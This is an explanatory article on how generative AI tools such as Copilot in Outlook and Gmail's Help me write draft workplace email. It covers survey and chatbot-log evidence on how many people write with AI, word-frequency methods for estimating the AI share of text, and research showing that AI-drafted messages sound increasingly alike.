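# How generative AI is changing professional writing and workplace communication

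## Workplace writing and the tools that draft it

People use generative AI to correct, reword, draft and answer workplace texts such as emails, reports, job applications and company announcements. These tools run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Office workers had long had spelling checkers and ready-made replies. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser could get a whole letter from a one-line request. Microsoft and Google have since built the same ability into Outlook and Gmail.

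AI-assisted writing is any writing that an LLM was used to write or edit, even if it only corrected punctuation. An AI-drafted message is one whose first full version an LLM wrote, whether or not a person then edited it. AI-drafted messages are a subset of AI-assisted writing, which also includes many messages first drafted by a person.

### What a work message does

Suppose an employee writes to a manager:

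> Hi Dana, could I take 12 to 16 April off? The Hartley figures go out on the 9th, and Sam has agreed to cover the phones. I know it's a busy month, so tell me if another week would suit the team better.

The email informs Dana of the dates, the state of the Hartley work and who will answer the phones. It also coordinates everyone's work by giving Dana a decision to make and putting Sam's commitment on record. Once Dana replies, all three can plan the same week without a meeting.

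Dana will probably also draw conclusions that the employee never wrote down. Arranging cover before asking suggests competence. The last sentence suggests some regard for the team, and the detail throughout suggests that the employee put a little effort into the request. A feature of a message from which the reader infers something unstated about the sender is a signal. (The formal theory of signals adds an account of what they cost to send.)

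Social psychologists group many of these inferences into judgments of warmth, meaning whether a person intends to help or harm, and competence, meaning whether the person can act on that intention. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates warmth by comparing a colleague who thanks the cleaning staff every day unprompted with a manager who thanks his own staff only when HR sends a reminder. Even if their words were identical, most of us would trust the colleague more. Such evidence is never conclusive, since a cold person can write a kind note. We can also judge a message differently from its sender. A friend's hasty text full of typos may annoy us without affecting the friendship.

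Messages vary widely in how much of their value lies in their signals. A note congratulating a colleague on a promotion gives no new information and asks for nothing, so nearly all it can do is show that the sender noticed and cared enough to write. If an LLM writes the leave request from accurate notes, Dana still gets the right dates and can still make a decision. But Dana can no longer be sure that the last sentence reflects the sender's own consideration, because the model may have added the considerate tone unasked. That doubt applies to almost the whole congratulatory note, since it contains little besides its tone.

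### A name for it

The standard term for this situation, "AI-mediated communication", is older than ChatGPT. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, used it for communication between people in which a computer system changes, extends or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to achieve a communication goal. Earlier research on email and texting had treated the technology as a channel, assuming that senders produced their own messages and that receivers believed they did. Hancock and colleagues argued that neither assumption was safe any longer, and noted that senders commonly did not disclose the software's part.

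The three researchers' definition excludes talking to Siri or Alexa, because the assistant does not stand in for another person. It also excludes email filters and the ranking of social media feeds, because the researchers thought a concept covering every algorithm between two people would be too broad to guide research. The definition does include software that works for the receiver. Most tools in 2020 served senders, but the researchers expected that to change.

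### From suggested replies to inbox agents

Gmail's Smart Reply offered the recipient of an email a few short answers to choose from, and its Smart Compose suggested endings for words and sentences as the user typed. *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2022) defines smart replies as short, complete and plausible suggested replies that save the user time. If a sender asks "Did you print the document?", one version of Google's system might offer "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't".

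At first, Smart Reply's most common suggestion was "I love you", whether the email came from a sibling or the boss, because the model had no information about the relationship. Google added filters for emotional statements. It also made the system include a negative reply when the top three contained a positive one but no negative one, and limited the choices to a fairly small list of replies that people had vetted. The main difference between Smart Reply and later LLM tools is that an LLM composes text of any length on any subject instead of choosing from a list.

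ChatGPT could draft a reply to an email from late 2022, but users had to paste the email into the chatbot and paste the answer back. Drafting tools inside email programs removed the need for this copying. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, came to the Outlook apps in 2024 with summaries, full drafts and a writing coach, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in Outlook gains voice experience* (2025). Google's counterpart is Help me write, which runs on its Gemini models. In January 2026 Google announced a larger overhaul of Gmail (*Google takes first steps toward an AI product*), which has more than 3 billion users according to Munis (2026). The overhaul included Suggested Replies, a successor to Smart Reply that BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI* describes as more personalized.

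The newest tools are agents, programs that carry out a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision. The technology site Thurrott reported that in April 2026 Microsoft opened an experimental version of Copilot to members of Frontier, its early-access program. Users tell it how to run their inbox, and they can watch as it sorts messages, drafts follow-ups and reschedules conflicting meetings. Other agents run outside the email program and connect through interfaces that email services provide for software. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) mentions OpenClaw as one that people already use on sensitive business correspondence, and notes the security risks of giving an agent that kind of access.

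### What Outlook and Gmail offer in late 2026

Both programs now write complete emails on request. On November 10, 2026, Google (2026) began extending Help me write and automatic summaries of long threads to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for companies and schools. Both features are on by default, and users or their administrators can turn them off. The version everyone receives does not draw on the user's own files or style. Microsoft's equivalent requires a Copilot license. For license holders, Microsoft's *Collaborate with Copilot while drafting email* (2026) announced a side-by-side drafting view, also on by default, to be rolled out from mid-July to the end of August.

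In October, *Google is working on a simpler, faster way* (Gangwar, 2026) described an unreleased Gmail design in which a new email opens with a box labeled "Describe your message". If Google ships it, writers will see the option to draft by prompt as soon as they open a new email, instead of having to go through several steps to reach it.

For readers, Gmail places an overview at the top of long threads. In October, Workspace users began getting an AI Inbox that lists priorities and Gmail Live, which answers spoken questions about their mail, though so far both are limited to English speakers in the United States (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). Outlook also summarizes threads, and in November Microsoft previewed Today, a briefing on email, calendar and chats (Touil, 2026, *Microsoft Today*). A sender can therefore use AI to expand one line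 into a four-paragraph email, which the recipient's AI then reduces to one line.

In Outlook, Copilot can also archive, delete, flag or move emails and create rules for future ones when the user types a command. Microsoft requires confirmation only when a command affects more than five emails. Copilot can also answer meeting invitations under standing instructions, such as always accepting the manager's if the time is free. In *Copilot in Outlook*, Vargas (2026) announced that function for general use in March. Vargas described a more cautious approach to ordinary emails, in which early-access users could request and send a message inside the chat window but had to review it before it was sent.

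### How an AI-drafted email comes about

To draft an email in Outlook, the writer opens Draft with Copilot, types a prompt, chooses a length and tone, and selects Generate, according to Microsoft's *Draft an email message with Copilot in Outlook*. In Microsoft's sample prompt, the writer tells Copilot to let the team know about a decision to use clay shingles and that they should go ahead to meet the deadline. The prompt already contains everything the team needs to know, so the model only has to turn it into an email.

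Next, the program adds context. For a reply, this includes the earlier thread, and newer versions search much more widely. Barnes (2026), in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*, gives the example of a prompt asking for "a quick status email to Aisha" about a series of national park tours. The prompt doesn't include the status, so Gmail looks up the dates and budgets in past emails, chats and stored files. It also imitates the user's style from earlier messages. This is convenient, but the sender now has to check facts they didn't put in the prompt, including figures they may be seeing for the first time.

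The model then receives the instruction and context as one text and predicts what comes next, piece by piece, until the draft is complete. Because it usually picks each piece partly at random from several likely options, the same prompt can produce a different email on a second try.

In Outlook, the writer can keep the draft, generate another or change the prompt, and can still edit a kept draft before sending it. Revision has become more interactive during 2026. Copilot can present questions about goal, audience and tone and update the text as the writer answers. Gmail used to offer only preset changes such as Polish, Formalize and Shorten, but since July paying users can type any instruction, such as a request to add a deadline, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026). Retention is the share of words in the sent message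 that come from the AI draft, ranging from 100 percent for a writer who keeps everything to close to zero for one who starts over by hand.

Researchers disagree about how much control people keep when software suggests what to write. Hancock and colleagues thought that users of smart replies kept substantial control, since they can choose, alter or ignore a suggestion. Wenker objects that people who are in a hurry or have come to rely on the software do not really weigh the options, and that merely seeing a suggestion can steer what they write next. Wenker concluded from a crowdsourced experiment and interviews that suggestions affect both users' wording and their behavior, although the tools can also extend users' control. That work concerned replies of a few words. The worry seems stronger for full drafts in one respect, because checking four paragraphs takes real effort and is easy to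 skip. But writing a prompt seems to leave people with some control, since they settle on a purpose before any suggested text appears.

### Levels of help

"Written with AI" can describe any of the following, and they have rather different consequences for what a reader may infer.

| Level | What the person supplies | What the software supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | The full text | Spelling and grammar | Autocorrect, grammar checkers |
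| Rewording | The full text | New phrasing, tone or length | Gmail's Formalize and Shorten, Outlook's Coaching by Copilot |
| Drafting from notes | The purpose and the main facts | The first full version | Help me write, Draft with Copilot |
| Composing and replying unaided | A standing instruction or a general goal | The content, the wording and sometimes the decision to send | Copilot answering meeting invitations, inbox agents |

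In the leave request, a correcting tool would fix a misspelled "Hartley". A rewording tool might soften the opening question. With a drafting tool, the employee types the dates, the deadline and Sam's name, and the model writes the rest, perhaps including the line about a busy month. An agent working unaided could find a flight booking in the calendar and ask Dana for the week off.

The levels are a simplification. Hancock and colleagues distinguish between the magnitude of the software's changes, which ranges from fixing a typo to writing a whole message, and its autonomy, or how much it works without the sender's supervision. The two often increase together, but Smart Reply writes every word of a reply and cannot send one until the user picks it. Gmail's email to Aisha is also hard to place, because the writer prompts the software and reviews the result, as in drafting from notes, but the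 software finds the notes.

People's reactions may also depend on what the help is for. Hancock and colleagues observed that users widely accept software that makes a message clearer, such as autocorrect or machine translation, but that acceptance is much less certain when the software improves the impression the sender makes. Participants in experiments cannot always tell these cases apart. The label that Khadpe and colleagues showed to participants, "parts of this message were written with the help of AI", would be true of an apology with one reworded sentence and also of one that the sender requested in five words and barely read.

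## How much business writing is drafted with AI

No one has a reliable figure for the share of business writing that starts as an AI draft. The available evidence comes from surveys of how many people use AI, chatbot logs of what they ask it to do, and statistical analysis of published text. Only text analysis estimates how much of the writing came from an LLM, and researchers can apply it only to texts they can obtain, such as press releases and job postings. Companies rarely give researchers access to their email, so estimates for email rely mainly on senders' own reports.

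### What employees report

In August 2026, 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the US population, so these figures are more trustworthy than those from a typical online poll. Daily use reached 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services. In the other seven industries, it ranged from 8 to 17 percent.

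Workers' use of AI has grown quickly. In 2023, 21 percent used it at least a few times a year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from Gallup's data. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) reports that the figure had reached 45 percent by August 2025, with 10 percent using AI daily. Over the following year, the share of employees who used AI at all grew by less than a fifth, while the share who used it daily grew by more than half. Much of the recent growth therefore seems to come from existing users using AI more often.

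In the second quarter of 2026, 51 percent of AI users said they used it for writing and editing, 49 percent for search or research and 39 percent for general assistance or problem-solving (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Since 52 percent of employees used AI that quarter, about 27 percent of all US employees used it to write or edit.

Gallup's 27 percent is probably the best estimate of how many Americans write with AI at work, but it includes both people who used AI once to reword an email and people who use it to draft forty emails a day. "Writing and editing" also covers everything from fixing commas to composing a whole report. Gallup has a separate category for managing email and communication, so the figure may leave out some people who use AI only for email.

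### What people ask chatbots to write

Chatbot companies have records of what their users type, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort a representative sample of consumer-account conversations by topic. OpenAI, whose economists ran the study with David Deming of Harvard, says the sample contained 1.5 million conversations.

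Writing was the most common use at work, making up 40 percent of work-related messages in June 2025, according to a passage of the study that National Review quotes. The category includes producing emails and documents, as well as editing, critiquing, summarizing and translating text the user provides.

In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify their own text. If the same split holds at work, requests for entirely new text make up only about 13 percent of work messages. People who write with AI may therefore use it more often to rework a text than to draft one. The split is a rough guide because a summary counts as modified text even if ChatGPT generated every word of it.

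Writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of all ChatGPT messages, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study. People didn't necessarily write less with ChatGPT, since total use was growing fast. Personal use grew faster than work use, rising from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of messages.

Writing's share of work conversations seems to have stayed near 40 percent. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) report a global figure of 39.6 percent from OpenAI's Signals, a dataset that begins in July 2024. Their own figure for Australian users was 38 percent, based on transcripts from WildChat, which gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to record their conversations. Such volunteers may not be typical. A separate paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that writing accounted for 28 to 42 percent of work conversations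 in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where common tasks included professional email, résumés and job applications. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* still listed writing among ChatGPT's three leading uses worldwide.

All the OpenAI figures come from accounts that individuals manage. The figures probably underrepresent business use because they exclude accounts that companies buy for their staff, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

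*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified about 175,000 prompts that people typed into Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat during one week of February 2026. It estimates that 82 to 89 percent of the chatbot's use is for work. Almost a quarter of the prompts asked Copilot to edit text. In every occupation the paper lists, reworking existing content was much more common than generating new content. In marketing, for example, the shares were 35 and 15 percent, and in customer support they were 32 and 10 percent. Between June and September 2025, the share of prompts for reworking content rose from under 22 percent to 28.5 percent, while the share for generating it stayed about the same.

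These results support the idea that people use AI more for rewording than for drafting, but Counts and colleagues studied only the chat window. Their data don't include requests made with Draft with Copilot inside Outlook. Since that button exists to produce first drafts, the logs may well understate drafting.

The larger problem with logs is that they show how much chatbot use is writing, when we need to know how much writing involves a chatbot. If 40 percent of work messages to ChatGPT concern writing, AI could have contributed to 2 percent of a company's documents or to 60 percent. Logs also end when the user copies the text, so they don't show whether the user sent it or how much of the draft they kept.

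### Estimating AI's share from word frequencies

LLMs use some words much more often than people do. Weixin Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, measured how often such words appeared in peer reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A sentence in the 2024 reviews was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" (Liang, 2026, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*).

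One "meticulous" proves nothing about a particular review, since people use the word too. But if it suddenly becomes common across thousands of texts, the size of the increase gives an idea of how many sentences came from an LLM. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied this reasoning to business texts. They treat any large collection of recent text as a mixture of human sentences and AI sentences, and use α (alpha) for the AI share. For any given word:

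> observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Suppose a word occurs in 0.1 percent of human sentences and 1.1 percent of AI sentences. In a batch of new press releases it occurs in 0.3 percent of sentences. Then:

> 0.3 = (1 − α) × 0.1 + α × 1.1
>
> 0.2 = α × 1.0
>
> α = 0.2, or 20 percent

The observed frequency is a fifth of the way from the human value to the AI value, so about a fifth of the sentences came from an LLM.

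A single word would be a fragile basis for an estimate, because words also come into fashion for other reasons. The full method therefore uses many words at once. It needs two reference collections. One consists of texts from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. To make the other, the researchers have an LLM generate texts of the same kind. From these they calculate how probable each new sentence x would be as human writing, P(x), and as AI writing, Q(x). They then look for the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the α that maximizes this sum over all sentences:

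> Σ log[(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)]

A sentence with several typical AI words pushes the estimate up, and a sentence without any pushes it down slightly.

The method estimates what share of a whole collection was written with AI, without labeling individual texts. This is an advantage because tools that label individual texts have made some serious mistakes. In an early test that Liang also describes, seven detectors classified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated.

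To check their method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI texts in known proportions. When a set of consumer complaints contained no AI text, the estimate was 1.8 percent. With 25 percent AI text, it was 26.5 percent. The results for press releases were similar, with errors of at most 3.3 percentage points. For both, the estimates were always slightly too high.

These tests show that the method works when the AI text resembles the reference collection, but not whether it works for text that people have edited heavily or that comes from a model with a different style. Liang and colleagues consider this perhaps their biggest limitation, and suggest reading their results as a lower bound. The method could also overestimate AI use. If people start using "meticulous" themselves after reading it in AI text, the method will count some of their sentences as AI writing.

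### Press releases, job postings and complaints up to 2024

Liang and colleagues analyzed business texts from January 2022 to September 2024. Their results don't cover current use, but they are still the most direct measurements of AI in business writing.

| Texts | Number in the dataset | Estimate for human-written text | Last estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 687,241 | 1.5% | 17.7% | August 2024 |
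| Company press releases | 537,413 | 2–3% | 23.8% on Newswire, 16.5% on PRNewswire | September 2024 |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | 304.3 million (firms of all sizes) | 0–2% | 5–10%, depending on the profession | October 2023 |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | 2.5% | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 |

The third column gives the false-positive rate, the share of AI writing that the method finds where there is none. This rate is too low to explain the increases after ChatGPT's release, but the final estimates need a small downward correction. Based on the validation tests, the estimate of 17.7 percent for complaints corresponds to a true share of about 16 percent, and the estimate of 23.8 percent for Newswire to about 21 percent. The method also misses some AI-written text, and counting it would raise these figures by an unknown amount.

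The percentages refer to sentences, so an estimate of 24 percent for press releases could mean that an LLM wrote a quarter of them entirely, or that companies wrote all of them and had an LLM reword a quarter of the sentences. The method also can't distinguish drafting from thorough rewording, since both leave AI phrasing in the text. Light correction seems to affect the estimates less. In the peer reviews, Liang found that proofreading with ChatGPT could not by itself explain the increase.

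The estimates for job postings varied widely with the age and size of the firm. The estimate for all firms was only 3 to 4 percent, but large companies dominate that sample. Liang and colleagues note that large companies have staff to write postings and often run the same one several times a year. Among firms with no more than two vacancies a year, the estimate was 14.1 percent for those founded after 2015 and 4.0 percent for those founded before 1980. A ten-person startup probably has no one whose job is to write vacancy notices, so it has more to gain from drafting them with AI.

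The complaints are letters from consumers to a regulator about banks and other financial companies, so they show what businesses receive. Areas with fewer college graduates had a slightly higher AI share (19.9 percent, against 17.4 percent elsewhere), although new technology usually spreads first among people with more education. Liang and colleagues suggest that LLMs may help people who find formal letters difficult. That is plausible, but the comparison is between areas, so it can't show which residents used an LLM.

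### Whether adoption leveled off

In all four kinds of text, the AI share rose steeply a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then its growth slowed or stopped. On Newswire, the share was 24.3 percent in December 2023 and 23.8 percent nine months later. In complaints, it reached 15.3 percent by August 2023 and rose only 2.4 percentage points over the next year.

Liang and colleagues suggest that adoption may have stopped growing because everyone who wanted to use an LLM for this work already did, while cost, regulation or worries about authenticity held back the rest. Alternatively, they suggest, adoption may have continued while AI text became harder to recognize, because the models improved and people learned to use them better.

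When researchers repeated the press release analysis with reference texts from an August 2024 GPT-4 model instead of the older GPT-3.5, the estimates rose only slightly and still leveled off. This is evidence against the idea that newer models simply escaped detection. But the analysis only tests text as the model produces it, so it provides little evidence about writers who edit their drafts or ask for a plainer style.

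Later data from the web make the recognition problem look more serious. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) counted several features typical of AI text on English-language web pages:

| Occurrences per 10,000 words | January 2023 | January 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
| Typical AI words, such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
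| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The frequency of the AI words on Pew's list more than doubled in 2023 and then hardly changed for two years. Over those two years, the use of em dashes doubled, and the share of .com pages that Pew's detector flagged as AI-written rose from 3.8 to 9.4 percent. Someone who looked only at the words would have concluded that AI writing stopped spreading in early 2024, which is roughly what Liang and colleagues saw in business texts. Their method uses far more words than Pew's list, and they updated it once, so the comparison shows only that a plateau like theirs can be misleading.

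Surveys show that AI use at work has kept growing, which also suggests that the figure for press releases has risen, but this isn't decisive. People who write press releases for a living may have been among the first to adopt LLMs and may have reached their limit in 2023, while accountants and nurses were only starting. Still, it would be unwise to quote 24 percent as the current figure, which could easily be much higher by now.

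### What the web shows in 2026

The latest figures for press releases and job postings appear to be from 2023 and 2024. Studies of web pages, many of which belong to businesses, are the closest thing to a newer estimate.

Pew collected almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through an AI detector called Open Pangram. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over one-third.

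The higher figure is the better comparison for business writing, because emails and press releases are new when people send them, and an average that includes web pages from 2015 isn't informative. Even so, a third of pages doesn't mean a third of the text, because Pew counts a page if an LLM wrote or substantially edited it. Liang and colleagues instead estimate a share of sentences.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate for the web as a whole. The researchers analyzed 5.1 million pages from the same archive, in all languages, and estimate that about 24 percent of the pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages alone, the estimate is 32.8 percent, more than three times Pew's 10 percent.

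Several differences in method could contribute to this gap. Pew reports the share of pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues also use Open Pangram, but they add a second detector for English pages and adjust for AI text that the detectors miss and human text that they flag by mistake. They leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters, and their definition includes any text that someone revised with an LLM. It isn't clear how much each difference matters. Until someone reconciles the two results, a fair estimate for English-language pages of all ages is somewhere between a tenth and a third.

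The studies agree much better on where AI text is common. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5 percent for .com pages, 14.6 percent for .org and about 6 percent for .edu and .gov. Pew's percentages are lower, but its ranking is the same, with much higher percentages for commercial sites than for university and government sites.

Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites by how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most prominent group, which includes Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5 percent in the least prominent group. The least prominent group consists largely of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The least-linked sites include a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. This result fits with the job postings, where small firms also used LLMs more.

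Their data also suggest that the AI share of new pages did not stop rising in 2024. The share of all pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the AI share of new pages had leveled off in 2024, growth in the total would probably have slowed as AI pages gradually replaced old ones. Visokay and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from the company Graphite, which found a roughly stable AI share among newly published English-language articles from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share may have leveled off for articles but not for other kinds of pages, such as company sites and product descriptions.

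The amount of AI-generated text varies with the kind of writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that 9.1 percent of recent newspaper articles were partly or entirely AI-generated. False positives can't explain much of this, since the detector wrongly flagged only about 0.08 percent of human texts in an outside test. Newspaper articles carry a byline and usually go through an editor, while product descriptions are unsigned. Given this difference, one might expect personal emails to contain less AI text than company websites, but no one has tested this.

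### What is known about email

The mixture method could in principle measure AI's share of email. It pools thousands of sentences, so short messages would not be much of a problem. Detectors that judge each text separately would struggle more, because they are least accurate on short texts. The leave request to Dana has about 200 characters, well under the minimum that Visokay and colleagues set for a web page. The main difficulty would be getting the data, because a researcher would need a large set of a company's emails from before ChatGPT and another from today, and few companies would want to hand over either.

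The remaining evidence is self-reported, and the surveys that ask specifically about email tend to come from companies with something to sell. A typical example is *When AI Sends the Layoff Email*, for which ZeroBounce, a company that sells email marketing tools, surveyed 750 employees and 250 managers in the United States. Twenty-four percent of the employees said they used AI every day to draft or edit work emails. The managers estimated that AI wrote 16 percent of the messages they sent, and 8 percent of the managers said they used it for at least half their messages.

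ZeroBounce's figures are too weak to rely on. The managers' estimate at least gives a share of messages, which is the right measure, but it rests on 250 people's guesses about their own habits, and ZeroBounce doesn't explain how it found them. Better data from Gallup show that 16 percent of US employees use AI daily for any purpose, so ZeroBounce's figure of 24 percent of employees for email alone is hard to believe for the whole workforce. A quarter of the employees ZeroBounce surveyed worked in technology, which may explain part of the difference.

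In 2026, a claim began to circulate that people write only 13 percent of the world's email. It comes from Hostinger, a web-hosting company, and reached a wide audience through TechRadar's *'Email is at an inflection point'*. The other 87 percent is email from automated systems of every kind, including marketing campaigns, social network notifications and messages from business software, so it is not an estimate of how much email AI writes. Most of these systems don't need an LLM. The figure includes emails that shops produce by filling a customer's name and order number into a template, as they did decades before ChatGPT.

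The figure is therefore good evidence of how much bulk mail there is, but almost no evidence of how much email is drafted with AI. It may even count AI drafts as human-written. According to TechRadar, the mail that Hostinger found to be mostly human-written came from personal email providers and low-volume senders. If a manager asks Copilot to write an email and sends it to one colleague, that email would probably fall within the 13 percent.

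## Why AI-drafted messages sound alike

Homogenization means that texts by different writers become measurably more alike. Most of the evidence suggests that AI has this effect, and the way the tools work explains much of it. The evidence comes from experiments in which people write work emails for researchers, and from large collections of stories, articles and essays. No one seems to have measured homogenization in companies' own email.

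### One request, two drafts

The table shows what an LLM tends to produce from a bare prompt and what it can produce when the writer supplies the facts behind the leave request to Dana.

| | Bare prompt | Prompt with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ask my manager for a week off in April. | Ask Dana for 12 to 16 April off. Hartley figures go out on the 9th, Sam covers the phones. Busy month, so I can move it. Keep it short. |
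| Draft | Dear [Manager's Name], I hope you are doing well. I am writing to request a week of leave in April. I will ensure that all my responsibilities are up to date before my absence, and I will coordinate with the team to minimize any disruption. Please let me know if you need any further information. Thank you for your time and consideration. | Hi Dana, I'd like to take 12 to 16 April off. The Hartley figures go out on the 9th, and Sam is covering the phones. It's a busy month, so I can move the dates if another week is easier. |

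Any employee could send the first draft to any manager. Its only facts come from the prompt, and the model added a greeting, two promises and thanks. Dana can't approve the request without asking which week. Only someone who works with Sam and the Hartley figures could have written the second draft.

Real drafts show the same padding. For *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had LLMs draft emails asking a boss for three days off to attend a friend's wedding. A draft from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash opened with "I hope this email finds you well" and promised "comprehensive handovers for all critical responsibilities", although there were no handovers in the scenario.

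### Where the stock phrases come from

An LLM writes by predicting what comes next, so it tends to produce wording that many people have used before. After "I hope this email", a very likely continuation is "finds you well". In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) showed suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o to people who were writing to ask a boss for two weeks' leave. "Finds you well" was among the phrases the model suggested most often.

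AI-drafted messages sound alike partly because chatbots often run on settings that favor likelier wording, which makes common phrases even more common. Prediction alone can't explain the similarity, because if a model used each phrase exactly as often as people do, a thousand of its emails would vary about as much as a thousand human ones.

Training on human ratings probably narrows the range further. After a model has learned to predict text, AI companies adjust it toward the answers that people rate highly. A rater usually has to judge an email without knowing the sender or the recipient, so a polite, complete and agreeable draft is a safe choice, while a blunt one-liner that a close colleague would enjoy looks like a mistake. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that ratings from a limited group of people reinforce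 prevailing norms and filter out deviations. They offer both this and the tendency toward likely wording as explanations, but tested neither.

In *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered emails on their phones, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Every reply from the tool that wrote full drafts had a greeting, and all but one had a sign-off. When people wrote without AI, they left out the greeting in 8.5 percent of replies and the sign-off in 14.3 percent. The researchers also had to make their model suggest equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative answers, because it favored positive ones in their tests. Google had a similar problem with Smart Reply years earlier.

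A few models now supply this wording to hundreds of millions of people. Business letters followed formulas before AI too, but writers learned different ones from different bosses, schools and countries. The models also differ. In the drafts that Sakai and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 used 7.3 markers of politeness and indirectness per 100 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 10.3. But people at different companies who use the same model will still get drafts with the same stylistic patterns.

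Short prompts make the problem worse because the model has to fill in what the writer leaves out. Zindulka and colleagues told participants what to put in each reply but didn't give the AI those instructions, just as a real email program has no access to what its user has decided. Full replies that participants generated without typing anything missed a key fact 49 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for replies they wrote themselves. Most of the replies that missed something were still believable, which may be why people sent them.

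Writers mostly keep the stock phrases, so the messages they send still sound alike. In the same experiment, people sent 77.8 percent of the full drafts without editing them. Among the participants Sakai and colleagues analyzed, average retention was between 87 and 95 percent. These figures may overstate retention in real offices, since an email to an imaginary boss doesn't affect the writer's reputation.

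Sourati and colleagues also predict a feedback loop, in which AI text posted online becomes training material for later models and narrows their style further. Their data do not test this prediction.

### How much writing styles have converged

The broadest study on the subject, which Sourati and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as how varied its vocabulary is and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They then calculated the variance of these scores, which shows how widely the scores spread around their average. If half a team writes short sentences and the other half writes long ones, the variance is high, but it drops sharply if everyone switches to medium sentences, even though the average stays the same.

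The average complexity of language rose after ChatGPT's release, but complexity varied less. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, wrongly describes this result as a reduction in the complexity of language.

The study contains two kinds of evidence for this, of unequal strength. The first is a set of time series, running from 2018 to late 2023 or 2024, for Reddit stories, local news articles on the site Patch, and computer science abstracts. In all three, variance trended downward after ChatGPT's release. The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not for the news articles.

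These trends are suggestive at best. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. Only the news articles showed an abrupt drop at its release, but few local reporters can have adopted it by then, and AI use had no predictive value in that dataset. The Reddit result depends on a model that uses 20 months of past values to explain a series only 83 months long, so it could easily be fragile.

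The rewriting tests are much better evidence that AI causes the change. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rework 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral prompts such as a request to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. Because they compared the same texts before and after, only the AI's rewriting can explain the difference. They report that variance fell by 21 to 50 percent where the reduction was statistically significant. In their main results, it fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and text type. It rose by almost a quarter when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

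The rewritten texts largely kept their original meaning. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, 87 percent scored above 0.95 when compared with the originals.

None of the texts were emails, and all three models are now old. But the tests cover what seems to be the most common use of chatbots at work, reworking text people already have. Someone who writes every word of a draft and then asks a chatbot to polish it can still end up sounding more like everyone else.

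Sourati and colleagues also tested how much a text still reveals about its writer after AI rewrites it. They used speeches from the US Congress, student essays and other texts whose writers' traits were known from records or questionnaires. They trained programs to guess those traits from the original texts, then ran the programs on AI-rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for every trait. For gender, it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely better than the 0.24 for random guessing.

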